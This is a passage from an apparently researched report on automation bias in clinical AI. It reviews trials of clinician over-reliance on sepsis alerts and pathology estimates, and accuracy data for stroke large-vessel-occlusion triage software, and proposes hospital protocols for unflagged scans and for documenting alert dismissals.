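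The FDA assumes that urgency makes automation bias worse, and many clinicians would agree. Few experiments have tested this by varying how much time people have to decide, and their results are mixed.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested for over-reliance on AI among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

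In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who started on the correct side of a clinical cut-off moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference may be due to chance.

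The researchers also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate. They divided the change in the expert's estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. In this example, that would raise the expert's final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%.

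Relying on the software a little more may have been sensible, because the experts working alone were less accurate when rushed, and the software improved their accuracy overall. But they also relied on its estimates when these were wrong, which is dangerous.

The 7% figure also needs careful interpretation because it counts errors among all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The risk when the AI is wrong must therefore be higher. But some experts would probably have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. The first report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), adds that pathologists are normally pressed by a pile of specimens rather than a countdown. It also cites one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation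 and another that found the opposite. Outside medicine, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* supports the common view that time pressure increases reliance.

On this evidence, urgency probably makes people give somewhat more weight to software, but nobody has shown that it makes them accept many more wrong sepsis alerts. Hospitals still have good reason to set aside time for checking, because hurried clinicians make more mistakes of their own.

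### How far the experiments apply to hospital alerts

Only the experiments by Sivaraman and colleagues and by Festor and colleagues used sepsis cases, and both tested dosing advice, not alerts. The others used written cases, tissue images or mammograms, and none used stroke scans. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models comes from fixed written cases. A participant in such a study can't examine the patient, wait an hour to see what happens, or harm anyone.

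Error rates also differ. The advice was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Sepsis alerts are wrong far more often, about seven times in eight at Michigan. Staff who see that many false alerts are unlikely to trust them as much as the radiologists trusted their new product, so the mammography figures probably overstate how often clinicians would follow a false sepsis alert. Those figures may be a better guide to software that is usually right, including the same sepsis model when it gives no alert.

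### Recording a judgement first

Clinicians who commit to an opinion before they see the software's have something to compare it with. Festor and colleagues had every physician examine the patient and write a prescription before the recommendation appeared. This may help explain why the physicians stopped so many unsafe doses, but no comparison group saw the recommendation first. The order may matter less than this suggests, because clinicians working with a language model have reached similar accuracy whether they gave their own diagnosis before or after seeing the model's.

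The method doesn't suit a sepsis alert well, because the alert already reveals the software's assessment. The nearest equivalent is to ask the nurse or doctor a single question, such as "Do you suspect infection?", before the screen shows the score and the reasons for it. Answering with one tap should take less than ten seconds. A hospital shouldn't require a written assessment before treatment, because writing it could take minutes.

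Stroke triage software should send its notification at once, because waiting for a radiologist to read the scan would lose most of the time the software saves. The radiologist should still read the full scan before looking at the area the software marked.

### Showing the reasons

Explanations are the most popular safeguard, but the evidence for them is disappointing. In the best-known test, a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA*, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that their accuracy fell from 73.0% unaided to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and to 63.9% when those predictions came with explanations. The small improvement from explanations was not statistically significant.

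*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

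However, the model was also right more often when it produced its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. It also did not seem to help radiologists reject mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plainer answer. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did worst, with radiologists following a wrong first choice in up to 80% of cases.

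Studies disagree about how much harm a persuasive explanation does. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians stayed accurate even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more.

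Part of the difficulty may be that doctors don't use explanations to look for errors. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the physicians in their study. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when a recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong.

Longer explanations also take more time to read. Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain answers. At 240 words a minute, that is about half a minute more per case, which is acceptable once but adds up for a doctor who gets many false alerts. A sepsis alert should therefore show any long explanation only when the doctor taps for it.

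### Showing uncertainty

Telling clinicians which advice to doubt has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numeric rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

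The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the benefit. The light also depended on other models detecting the error. That would be harder for sepsis, because a second model using the same pulse, temperature and blood count would probably make many of the same mistakes.

A hospital can still copy the simpler part by adding a line to the alert, such as "About one in eight of these alerts is correct on this ward." The figure must come from local data. The line takes a few seconds to read and might reduce unnecessary treatment, but it could also encourage staff to dismiss true alerts, and no trial has tested it for sepsis.

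Offering several options is a less promising way to express doubt. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) suggested that indirect tools might help more than recommendations when the right sepsis treatment is hard to predict. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested that idea, physicians who saw two or three options to consider did about as well as unaided physicians, and those who saw options to avoid did significantly worse than those who saw one recommendation. Some physicians complained that the software showed opposing suggestions with similar confidence.

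### Withholding a prediction

Software can also withhold a prediction when a patient is unlike those in its training data. COMPOSER does this with conformal prediction. It compares a new patient's data with two reference groups of past patients, one with sepsis and one without. For each group, it measures how unusual the new patient is and calculates the share of the group that is at least as unusual. If that share is below a set limit for both groups, the software labels the case indeterminate and gives no prediction.

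Suppose the limit is 5%. A patient with a rare metabolic disease arrives, and only 1% of the sepsis group and 2% of the other group look as unusual as she does. Both figures are below the limit, so the software makes no prediction about her. A higher limit would screen out more unfamiliar patients but also leave more ordinary ones without a prediction.

This method catches unfamiliar cases, but the software can also be wrong about familiar ones. The man with a clot in his lungs has the pulse, blood pressure and temperature of many patients with sepsis, so the software might well make a confident but mistaken prediction about him. The study of COMPOSER's effect on mortality compared the whole system with no alert, so it can't show how much withholding predictions contributed.

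Withholding a prediction takes none of the clinician's time, but it can create false reassurance. If the screen looks the same for "low risk" and "no prediction", a nurse will reasonably assume that the software has rated the patient low risk. The screen should say that the patient has no score, and a nurse should check blood pressure, breathing and alertness by hand, which takes a couple of minutes.

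### Training on known failures

General training is not enough, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of it and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

A hospital can also train staff on the software's own failures, using cases from its silent run. Staff could review ten real cases, including a false sepsis alert for a patient with another dangerous condition, a patient with sepsis who never had an alert and one who had no score. Festor and colleagues recommend teaching staff which patients the system is intended for and what its limits are. They also found that a nurse following a script persuaded two junior physicians to accept an unsafe recommendation, which is a reason to train nurses and doctors together. A half-hour session doesn't delay treatment as long as someone covers the ward. The effect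 of this training on over-reliance is untested, so a hospital shouldn't count on it to make up for a poor alert.

### Loss of skill and practice without the tool

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists in Poland before and after their centres began using AI that points out growths in the bowel. In procedures done without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

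Sepsis recognition may not decline by a similar amount. Endoscopists use their AI continuously during a procedure, whereas a nurse may see one or two sepsis alerts a month and assesses patients without them every day. The greater risk is that staff gradually stop looking for sepsis in patients without an alert.

A hospital can check for over-reliance by measuring how long patients with sepsis wait for antibiotics when the software never flagged them. If that wait grows after launch while the speed of other care stays the same, staff may be treating the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

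Staff should practise without the software on past cases, because switching off alerts for real patients could harm them. Physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' trial took a median of 106 seconds per case, so ten cases would take about 18 minutes. These sessions also prepare staff for record system outages. No study has yet shown that the sessions preserve skill in recognising sepsis.

### Rejecting good advice

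Clinicians also reject correct advice. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that this aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. In the simulated ward, physicians said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. Because most recommendations were safe, these made up about two in five of all those they stopped. The pathology experts also seldom crossed the cut-off to agree with the AI, even when it was right.

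*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with an older model. Fifty physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians may have distrusted the model's good answers, or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

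In sepsis care, clinicians' distrust of AI may depend on the task. Five clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* were sceptical of AI advice on routine first steps, such as choosing antibiotics in a simple case, but more open to it for complex decisions. Clinicians in the TREWS study showed the same resistance to real alerts when they dismissed true ones.

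A countermeasure that only makes staff more suspicious of alerts will therefore do some harm. If a new warning led clinicians at Michigan to reject an extra tenth of all alerts, true and false alike, they would reject about nine more false alerts and one more true one for every 100 alerts. Delaying treatment for one patient with sepsis is a poor exchange for avoiding nine blood tests, but the choice is closer if each false alert would have led to several days of antibiotics.

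A hospital can test any countermeasure as it would test an explanation, using a mix of true and false alerts. The test should also include patients with sepsis whom the software did not flag, and it should record how long clinicians take. If a patient may be in septic shock, the hospital should leave out any step that delays treatment and have a senior doctor review the diagnosis once the first antibiotics are running.

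## Handling stroke scans the software does not flag

Stroke triage software may send no notification of a large vessel occlusion (LVO) because the patient's arteries are open, or because it missed a blockage, did not analyze the blocked artery, or failed to process the scan. A hospital therefore needs a routine that gets every patient a prompt diagnosis, whether or not the software sends a notification.

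### From the scanner to the radiologist's report

Before the radiologist reads the CT angiogram of the 66-year-old man who has lost his speech, the triage software analyses his arteries. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes two products that do this differently. RapidAI's RAPID CTA compares how much dye fills the arteries on each side of the brain, and a large enough difference suggests a blockage. JLK LVO, a Korean product, uses neural networks to trace the arteries and estimate the probability of a blockage.

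*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports that at the four Houston hospitals studied, the software took less than five minutes on average to analyze a scan, including the time to send the images. If the software flagged a suspected LVO, the stroke team often got the notification on their phones before staff could open the scan on the hospital's own viewing system. The thrombectomy specialist could then look at the preview in the app while the radiologist read the full scan.

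In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal explains that a reader has to scroll up and down through the slices to trace small arteries one by one, which he says is particularly hard on a smartphone in a brightly lit room. If the software has missed a blockage in a small branch, a physician who looks quickly at the preview may well miss it too.

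### What the device class allows

The FDA created the class for this software, 21 CFR 892.2080, when it authorised Viz.ai's product in February 2018. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the software notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent scan is ready for review. It does not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue, and normal care remains the default for every patient. The agency's product listing adds that the software gives no information from its analysis other than triage and notification. A product in this class should therefore not report that the arteries are open.

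The order also lists the ways such software could harm patients. It might fail to prioritise a scan that shows a blockage, or push other patients' scans down the queue. It might break down or analyse unsuitable images, and clinicians might use it to make the diagnosis. The FDA's main remedies are testing and labelling. The label must describe compatible scanners, situations where the software may fail, and its accuracy for different kinds of blockage.

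In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers because real-world use suggested that some might not know what stroke triage software was for. The agency explained that the software only prioritises scans, cannot rule out an LVO, and may not cover every artery in the brain. It warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death, but did not say how common the misunderstanding was or whether it had harmed anyone. In July 2023 the agency added a new accuracy study to the letter and left its advice unchanged.

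### Accuracy by artery

The internal carotid artery (ICA) supplies the front of the brain. Its main branch, the middle cerebral artery, begins as a single trunk (M1) that divides into smaller branches (M2). The vertebral and basilar arteries supply the back of the brain. Most products detect blockages in the ICA and M1 much better than blockages further along, such as those in the M2 branches.

*Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion...* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), the study that the FDA added, tested two cleared products, each at a different stroke centre. The manufacturer of the product at hospital A reported a sensitivity of 97% for the ICA and middle cerebral artery. In practice, the software caught 85.3% of blockages in the ICA and M1, and 68.5% of those in the ICA, M1 and M2. The other manufacturer reported 87.8% without specifying which segments this covered. Across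 all the main arteries, including those at the back of the brain, each product found only about 60% of blockages. The study treated the original radiology report as correct, so these figures leave out blockages that the radiologist also missed.

Newer studies give a wide range of results. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested Aidoc's software on 3,031 emergency scans from a Swedish region with ten hospitals. Ha and colleagues compared RAPID CTA and JLK LVO in 176 patients at a Korean hospital; one of the researchers works for JLK. RapidAI's *DUEL Study published in AJNR* reports that a hospital in San Jose, California, ran RapidAI's and Viz.ai's products side by side on two years of stroke alerts.

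| Study | Product | Sensitivity, large arteries | Sensitivity, smaller branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson and colleagues | Aidoc | 93% | 76% (medium vessels) |
| Ha and colleagues | RAPID CTA | 94% (M1) | 40% (M2) |
| Ha and colleagues | JLK LVO | 100% (M1) | 30% (M2) |
| RapidAI | RapidAI | 98% (ICA and M1) | Not reported |
| RapidAI | Viz LVO | 73.5% (ICA and M1) | Not reported |

The Korean M2 figures come from only about ten patients. The software can miss a blocked branch when blood reaches the tissue beyond it through neighbouring arteries, because the dye still fills the vessels there and the scan looks nearly normal. It also missed very short blockages. Each product missed nine LVOs, six of them in the same patients, so using both would still have missed those six.

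The San Jose result needs caution because the account comes from the company whose product won. The analysis also left out 66 of the 1,589 alerts, including scans that never reached the software and scans with poor contrast. A stroke team might have received no notification for such scans. Other comparisons favour RapidAI less. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* describes one with 50 patients, in which RapidAI found 74% of LVOs and Aidoc 78%. Delora, Hadjialiakbari and Percenti (2024), in *Viz LVO versus Rapid LVO in detection of large vessel occlusion*, found that RapidAI's product raised significantly more false flags than Viz.ai's. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* pooled 11 studies of several products and estimated a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, with large differences between studies.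 A hospital can't assume that a product's ranking elsewhere will hold on its own scanners.

### A thousand suspected strokes

The San Jose researchers counted complete blockages and severe narrowing of the ICA or M1 as LVOs, and found them in about one patient in ten. For 1,000 suspected strokes, the results are roughly as follows.

| | RapidAI | Viz LVO |
|---|---|---|
| LVOs flagged | 95 | 71 |
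| LVOs not flagged | 2 | 26 |
| False flags | 54 | 81 |
| No LVO and no flag | 849 | 822 |

With Viz LVO, about one unflagged scan in 33 shows an LVO. With RapidAI the figure is about one in 430.

Suppose the team prepares only when a notification arrives and otherwise waits for the radiologist's report, which delays care for each unflagged patient by 30 minutes. With Viz LVO, the 26 unflagged patients would lose 780 minutes in total. If notifications save 11 minutes per flagged patient, as in the Houston trial, the 71 flagged patients would save 781 minutes, so waiting would cancel out nearly all the time the software saves. With RapidAI, patients would lose 60 minutes and save 1,045.

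The 30-minute delay is an invented figure. The 11 minutes is an average for all treated patients in the trial, including any the software missed, so the saving per flagged patient may be larger. But the number of unflagged LVOs could also be higher. *Impact of pre-test probability on AI-LVO detection* (Olivé-Gadea, Mayol and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 groups of patients, and LVOs made up a smaller share of suspected strokes in San Jose than at most hospitals in the review. The median share among suspected strokes in hospital was 19%, which would nearly double the 26 missed cases.

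The table also omits blockages outside the ICA and M1. In the Houston trial, a third of the patients who had a thrombectomy had one of these blockages, including 21% with a blocked M2 branch. The specialist can't decide whether to treat a smaller branch without knowing that it is blocked.

For some scans, the software gives no result at all. Aidoc's software gave no valid output for 7.5% of the Swedish scans. At the two hospitals in the study by Kunst and colleagues, the figures were 11% and 3%.

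The radiologist will find most, but not all, of the blockages the software misses. In Sweden, routine radiology reports missed nine of 69 LVOs. At that rate, radiologists would miss about three of the 26 LVOs that Viz LVO left unflagged. If the team has taken the lack of a notification as reassurance, there may be no reason for anyone to look at those three scans again.

### Faster treatment and better recovery

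The Houston trial is good evidence that the software speeds up treatment. Four hospitals switched on the notifications one after another, in random order except that the academic centre went last. After adjustment, the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Nearly all of the reduction came after the first CT scan, when a notification could help. The researchers suggest that staff may also have worked faster because colleagues could see the alerts and messages.

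The trial did not show that the software improved recovery. At 90 days, 42% of patients treated with the software in use were living independently, compared with 32% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, so the result is compatible with substantial harm or benefit. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a far larger drop than would be expected from saving 11 minutes. The researchers had no clear explanation, though patients in the software group had somewhat fewer ICA blockages and symptomatic brain haemorrhages, differences that could be due to chance.

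The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy. Its results therefore leave out any patient whose LVO the software failed to flag and who never had the procedure, so the trial can't show whether the notifications made staff less alert to unflagged patients.

In a later, larger observational study, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2025) evaluated Brainomix's software at 26 hospitals. The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at these hospitals and from 1.6% to 2.6% at the other English hospitals. If the rate at the 26 hospitals had grown at the same relative pace as at the others, it would have reached about 3.7%, so the software may account for roughly 0.9 percentage points of the increase. The true effect could be larger, because more than two-thirds of the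 comparison hospitals were also using such software by the end of the study.

NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that, at hospitals that transfer patients elsewhere for thrombectomy, stays before transfer were 64 minutes shorter when staff used the software. Patients whose scans had AI support were also more likely to leave hospital with good function. But staff used the software for only 54% of patients after its introduction, and may have used it more often for those who already looked like candidates for thrombectomy. The researchers adjusted for age, stroke severity and other factors, but this can correct only part of any resulting bias. They had six-month recovery data for 22.6% of patients, too few to analyse. Several of the researchers work for Brainomix, although an independent body and clinical investigators carried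 out the analysis.

A Swedish study, *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026), has better follow-up. It compared 970 thrombectomy patients treated before and after a region introduced the same Brainomix software. The adjusted median time from CT to the start of the procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35, mainly because of gains at hospitals that transfer patients. The researchers had 90-day results for 92% of patients and found no significant difference in recovery.

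*The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* is a before-and-after study at one US hospital, and its authors include a Viz.ai employee. The median time from arrival to thrombectomy fell from 109 to 75 minutes after the hospital adopted the software, but the share of patients who died or went to a hospice hardly changed.

Faster thrombectomy improves recovery on average, so the software probably helps some patients, but most of these studies could not have detected an effect of the expected size. A hospital can reasonably buy the software to save time, but it shouldn't accept new delays for unflagged patients in return for a recovery benefit that nobody has yet measured reliably.

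### Starting the pathway on clinical signs

The man's loss of speech and weak right arm are reason enough to call the thrombectomy specialist while he is still in the scanner. The software's notification may speed up the next step, but the team shouldn't wait for it.

The Swedish region that Karlsson and colleagues studied already worked this way. Ambulance crews take the patient straight to the CT scanner, where the neurologist and radiology staff are waiting. The crew stays for 20 minutes in case the patient needs a transfer. The radiologist tells the neurologist the findings as each scan finishes. The region does not use the software's function for flagging thrombectomy candidates, but it still treated patients sooner after introducing the automated analysis.

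Starting on clinical signs will produce false alarms. In the review by Olivé-Gadea and colleagues, among patients whom ambulance crews' stroke scales marked as likely to have an LVO, a median of 35% had one, so about two in three early calls would be for patients without one. The early step should require few resources, such as a phone call to the specialist and a request for the ambulance to wait. The hospital can call in the full thrombectomy team once a physician has seen the blockage.

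Symptom severity is also an imperfect guide to whether a patient has an LVO. In the Houston trial, 23% of the patients who had a thrombectomy scored below 5 on the Rapid Arterial Occlusion Evaluation scale, a common cut-off for suspecting an LVO. Every patient with a suspected stroke therefore needs an angiogram and a prompt reading. Bansal says he may have 40 urgent scans on his list at once, and a flag shows him which to read next. That helps flagged patients but can push an unflagged stroke scan further down the list. A hospital can prevent this by setting one reading deadline for all suspected strokes, flagged or not.

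The hospital can test whether staff follow the rule by comparing how quickly the specialist hears about flagged and unflagged patients who turn out to have a large vessel occlusion. If the specialist hears about flagged patients after eight minutes and unflagged patients after 40, the team is waiting for the software to flag scans, regardless of the written protocol.

### Showing that a scan has no flag

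When no alert arrives, the team cannot tell whether the analysis was completed or failed. The software should therefore send a status message to the clinician who ordered the scan, without alerting the whole team.

| What happened | What the screen should show | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| The software suspects an LVO | "Suspected LVO. Read the full scan now." | Specialist and radiologist open the scan |
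| It finished without raising a flag | "No flag. An LVO is still possible. Radiologist's reading pending." | Continue the stroke pathway |
| It does not cover every artery | "Analysed: ICA and M1. Not analysed: M2 and basilar artery." | Radiologist checks the other arteries |
| It could not analyse the scan | "No result: poor contrast." | Radiologist reads the scan at once |
| The scan never arrived | "No scan received after 10 minutes." | CT staff resend it and phone the radiologist |

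The ten-minute limit is a suggestion, based on Houston's average processing time of less than five minutes. The screen should not use a green tick or words such as "negative", "clear" or "normal", because a doctor with several other patients may read any of these as a diagnosis.

A list of the arteries the software covers, taken from the product's current labelling, should appear next to the result, because few clinicians will look up the label during an emergency. If a manufacturer can't state which segments its software covers, as with one of the products that Kunst and colleagues tested, the hospital should get a written answer before the software goes live.

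To test the wording, hospitals might show 20 clinicians, including some who work nights, the man's symptoms and a mock-up of each version of the unflagged screen, then ask what they would do next. If anyone would call off the team or stop looking for a blockage, the wording needs to change. Local testing matters because the experiments on over-reliance did not use stroke scans.

To test the failure messages, staff can send the software an old angiogram with poor contrast or a missing set of slices, and disconnect the link to the server at a planned time. They should record which message appears, who receives it and how long it takes. The Houston hospitals sent test images from their scanners before switching on the notifications. A hospital should repeat these tests after every software update and every change to the scanner settings, since either can stop the analysis without anyone noticing.

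### Activating and cancelling the team

Any clinician who suspects an LVO, including an emergency nurse or a radiologist who finds a blockage on an unflagged scan, should be able to activate the stroke team. The app should have a button for this that notifies the same people as a software alert and opens the same images and message group. If the app creates message groups only for flagged patients, staff will have to coordinate care for the patients it missed through a chain of phone calls, which is slower.

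Cancelling should be just as easy, because false flags are common. In Viz LVO's San Jose results, they made up more than half of all flags. Without a quick way to cancel, the specialist might prepare for an unnecessary procedure or start to ignore the notifications. The cancellation message should name the person who cancelled and give the reason, and any other team member should be able to reopen the case with one tap.

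The menu of reasons for cancelling a stroke team activation should include "full scan shows open arteries" and "patient not suitable for thrombectomy", but not "no software flag". A nurse may have activated the team because the patient looked so ill despite the missing flag, and cancelling because there was no flag would put the software's result ahead of the nurse's judgment.

Staff can test this process in a night-time drill by timing how long a manual activation takes to reach the specialist's phone and comparing that with a software notification. They should also cancel a test case and have another clinician reopen it, to check that everyone notified of the cancellation is also notified of the reopening.

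### When the software and the radiologist disagree

If the radiologist sees a blockage on an unflagged scan, the team should act on that reading immediately, without rerunning the software or waiting for it to flag the scan. In the study by Andersson and colleagues, Aidoc's software missed 40 of the 218 blockages it was designed to find, so such cases will be routine.

A flag that the radiologist rejects is harder to handle, because the software is sometimes right. In Sweden, it found blockages in 42 patients whose radiology reports had missed them and raised 11 false flags, so about four in five of the flags that contradicted the report were correct. The figures from San Jose suggest a much lower share for Viz LVO. If radiologists there rejected all 81 false flags per 1,000 patients and also missed 13% of the 71 real LVOs, they would reject about 90 flags, of which about nine would be correct.

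A rejected Aidoc flag in the Swedish hospitals would clearly deserve a second look. Even if only one flag in ten were correct, a second look would still be worthwhile for a patient with severe symptoms, because it takes a few minutes and an untreated LVO can permanently disable someone. Each hospital should use its own scans to work out what share of flags are correct before deciding how much effort to put into reviewing rejected ones.

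The radiologist who looks again may not know where to look, since US triage software does not mark the suspected blockage. The patient's symptoms can suggest where to start. The man's loss of speech and weak right arm point to the left side of the brain, so the radiologist can start with the left middle cerebral artery and follow its branches. A CT perfusion scan may also help. The Korean specialists confirmed M2 blockages by checking whether the area with poor blood flow on perfusion maps matched the area the suspect branch supplies.

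If doubt remains about whether the artery is blocked, one named person must decide. The thrombectomy specialist is the natural choice, because he or she will decide on the procedure anyway. The specialist should first view the full-quality images and speak to the radiologist. At a hospital without a specialist on site, the radiologist and the receiving hospital's specialist should review the scan together by video or phone. Ten minutes is a reasonable limit for the whole discussion. If the patient has severe symptoms and the transfer ambulance is waiting, staff should prepare the transfer during the discussion and cancel it if the artery is found to be open.

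The same person should also decide cases where neither the software nor the radiologist has found a blockage but the neurologist still suspects one. The Swedish study counted a blockage only if the software or the radiology report flagged it, so nobody knows how many both missed. If the man's speech and arm have not improved and his scan looks normal, the neurologist should be able to ask for a second reading without having to argue against two negative results.

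The hospital can rehearse these rules by giving the night team three past scans on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, without the final diagnosis. If two people each think the other has the final say, or nobody can say who decides, the protocol needs rewriting before staff use it with patients.

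## Documenting decisions and reviewing overrides

A hospital needs two records of how staff responded to an alert. The audit log automatically records what the software showed and what each user did, with the time of each event. The clinician's note records the bedside findings, the clinician's judgement, the reason for it and the plan for reassessing the patient, none of which software can capture. If the log is complete, the note can be a few sentences long.

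### What the log should contain

A reviewer should be able to reconstruct from the log what the clinician saw at the time.

| Item | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The vendor or the hospital may have changed the model since |
| Inputs, with the time of each reading | The score may depend on a temperature from six hours earlier |
| Missing data | A low score means less if nobody had measured lactate |
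| Score and threshold | A score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than a very high one |
| What the screen displayed | The clinician may have seen only some of the inputs |
| Who received the alert, and when they opened it | An alert that never arrived is a different failure from one that staff ignored |
| Each response, including any handover to a colleague | Two people may each have thought the other was dealing with it |

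The log should keep the original values, because a laboratory may later correct a result and the chart will show only the new one. It should also store the scores of patients who never had an alert, because the hospital needs them to study the cases the software missed. One score every 15 minutes produces 96 rows per patient per day, which is very little data by hospital standards.

For stroke triage software, the log also needs to record whether the scan arrived, which arteries the software analysed, and when each team member opened the images.

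### A dismissal reversed after three hours

Suppose a 69-year-old woman with heart failure is on a medical ward. She becomes breathless late in the afternoon, and her sepsis score crosses the threshold at 17:40. The log might read as follows.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 17:40 | Model 2.3, threshold 30, score 41. Pulse 146, breathing rate 26, blood pressure 102/64. White cell count from 08:15, temperature from 11:50. No lactate result. |
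| 17:40 | Message to Nurse A's phone. Opened 17:43. |
| 17:44 | Nurse A passes the alert to Dr B, who accepts at 17:45. |
| 17:51 | Dr B opens the alert. Screen shows the score, all readings and "no lactate". |
| 17:52 | Dr B selects "not sepsis", reason "another cause explains the findings". Return time 20:30. |
| 20:30 | Alert returns to Dr C, on duty since 20:00. Score 47. Pulse 92, breathing rate 28, temperature 38.5. |
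| 20:52 | Dr C selects "sepsis likely" and opens the orders. |

Dr B's note, written at 17:56, is about 70 words long:

> She has been breathless for an hour. Her pulse is 146 and irregular, and the ECG shows new atrial fibrillation. Her temperature was 37.2 when I took it at 17:48. She has no cough, and the crackles at both lung bases fit her heart failure. I think the fast rhythm explains her breathing and blood pressure. I started a drug to slow her heart. She is due for a recheck at 20:30. If she is still breathless with a pulse below 100, she should be checked for infection.

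Dr C writes at 21:12:

> Her pulse is 92, but she is still breathless and her temperature is now 38.5. She has new crackles on the right side only. The rhythm no longer explains this. She probably has pneumonia with sepsis. I took cultures and lactate, and gave the first antibiotics at 21:08. I am giving fluid in small amounts because of her heart. I will see her again at 22:00.

Neither doctor copies out the score or the threshold. The most useful sentence is Dr B's last, where she says what would prove her explanation wrong. Dr C has never met the patient but can see at once that the pulse has slowed and the breathing hasn't improved.

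If Dr B had written only "alert dismissed", Dr C would not know at 20:30 whether anyone had examined the patient, what Dr B thought was wrong, or that the slower pulse had just undermined that explanation. He might wait, assuming that a colleague had already ruled out infection.

The log alone would mislead a later reviewer in a different way. It shows that Dr B opened the alert at 17:51 and dismissed it at 17:52, which looks careless, but her note shows that she was already at the bedside at 17:48. A doctor who dismissed the alert without seeing the patient could leave the same log entry. The full note also lets a reviewer criticize Dr B fairly. Her reasoning was sound, but she could see that there was no lactate result and didn't order the test.

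### Whether to require a reason

Hospitals disagree about whether clinicians should have to explain why they dismissed an alert. Supporters argue that anyone who dismisses a warning about a dangerous condition should be accountable for that decision, and that the hospital can't improve the alert without knowing why staff reject it. Opponents argue that the extra step delays care, produces meaningless clicks and encourages doctors to write for a lawyer instead of a colleague.

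The evidence on recorded reasons supports the opponents on one point. In the medication alert studies described earlier, many overrides came without a useful reason, and a plausible reason did not guarantee a sound decision. A hospital therefore can't use its list of reasons to measure how many dismissals were wrong and has to read charts instead.

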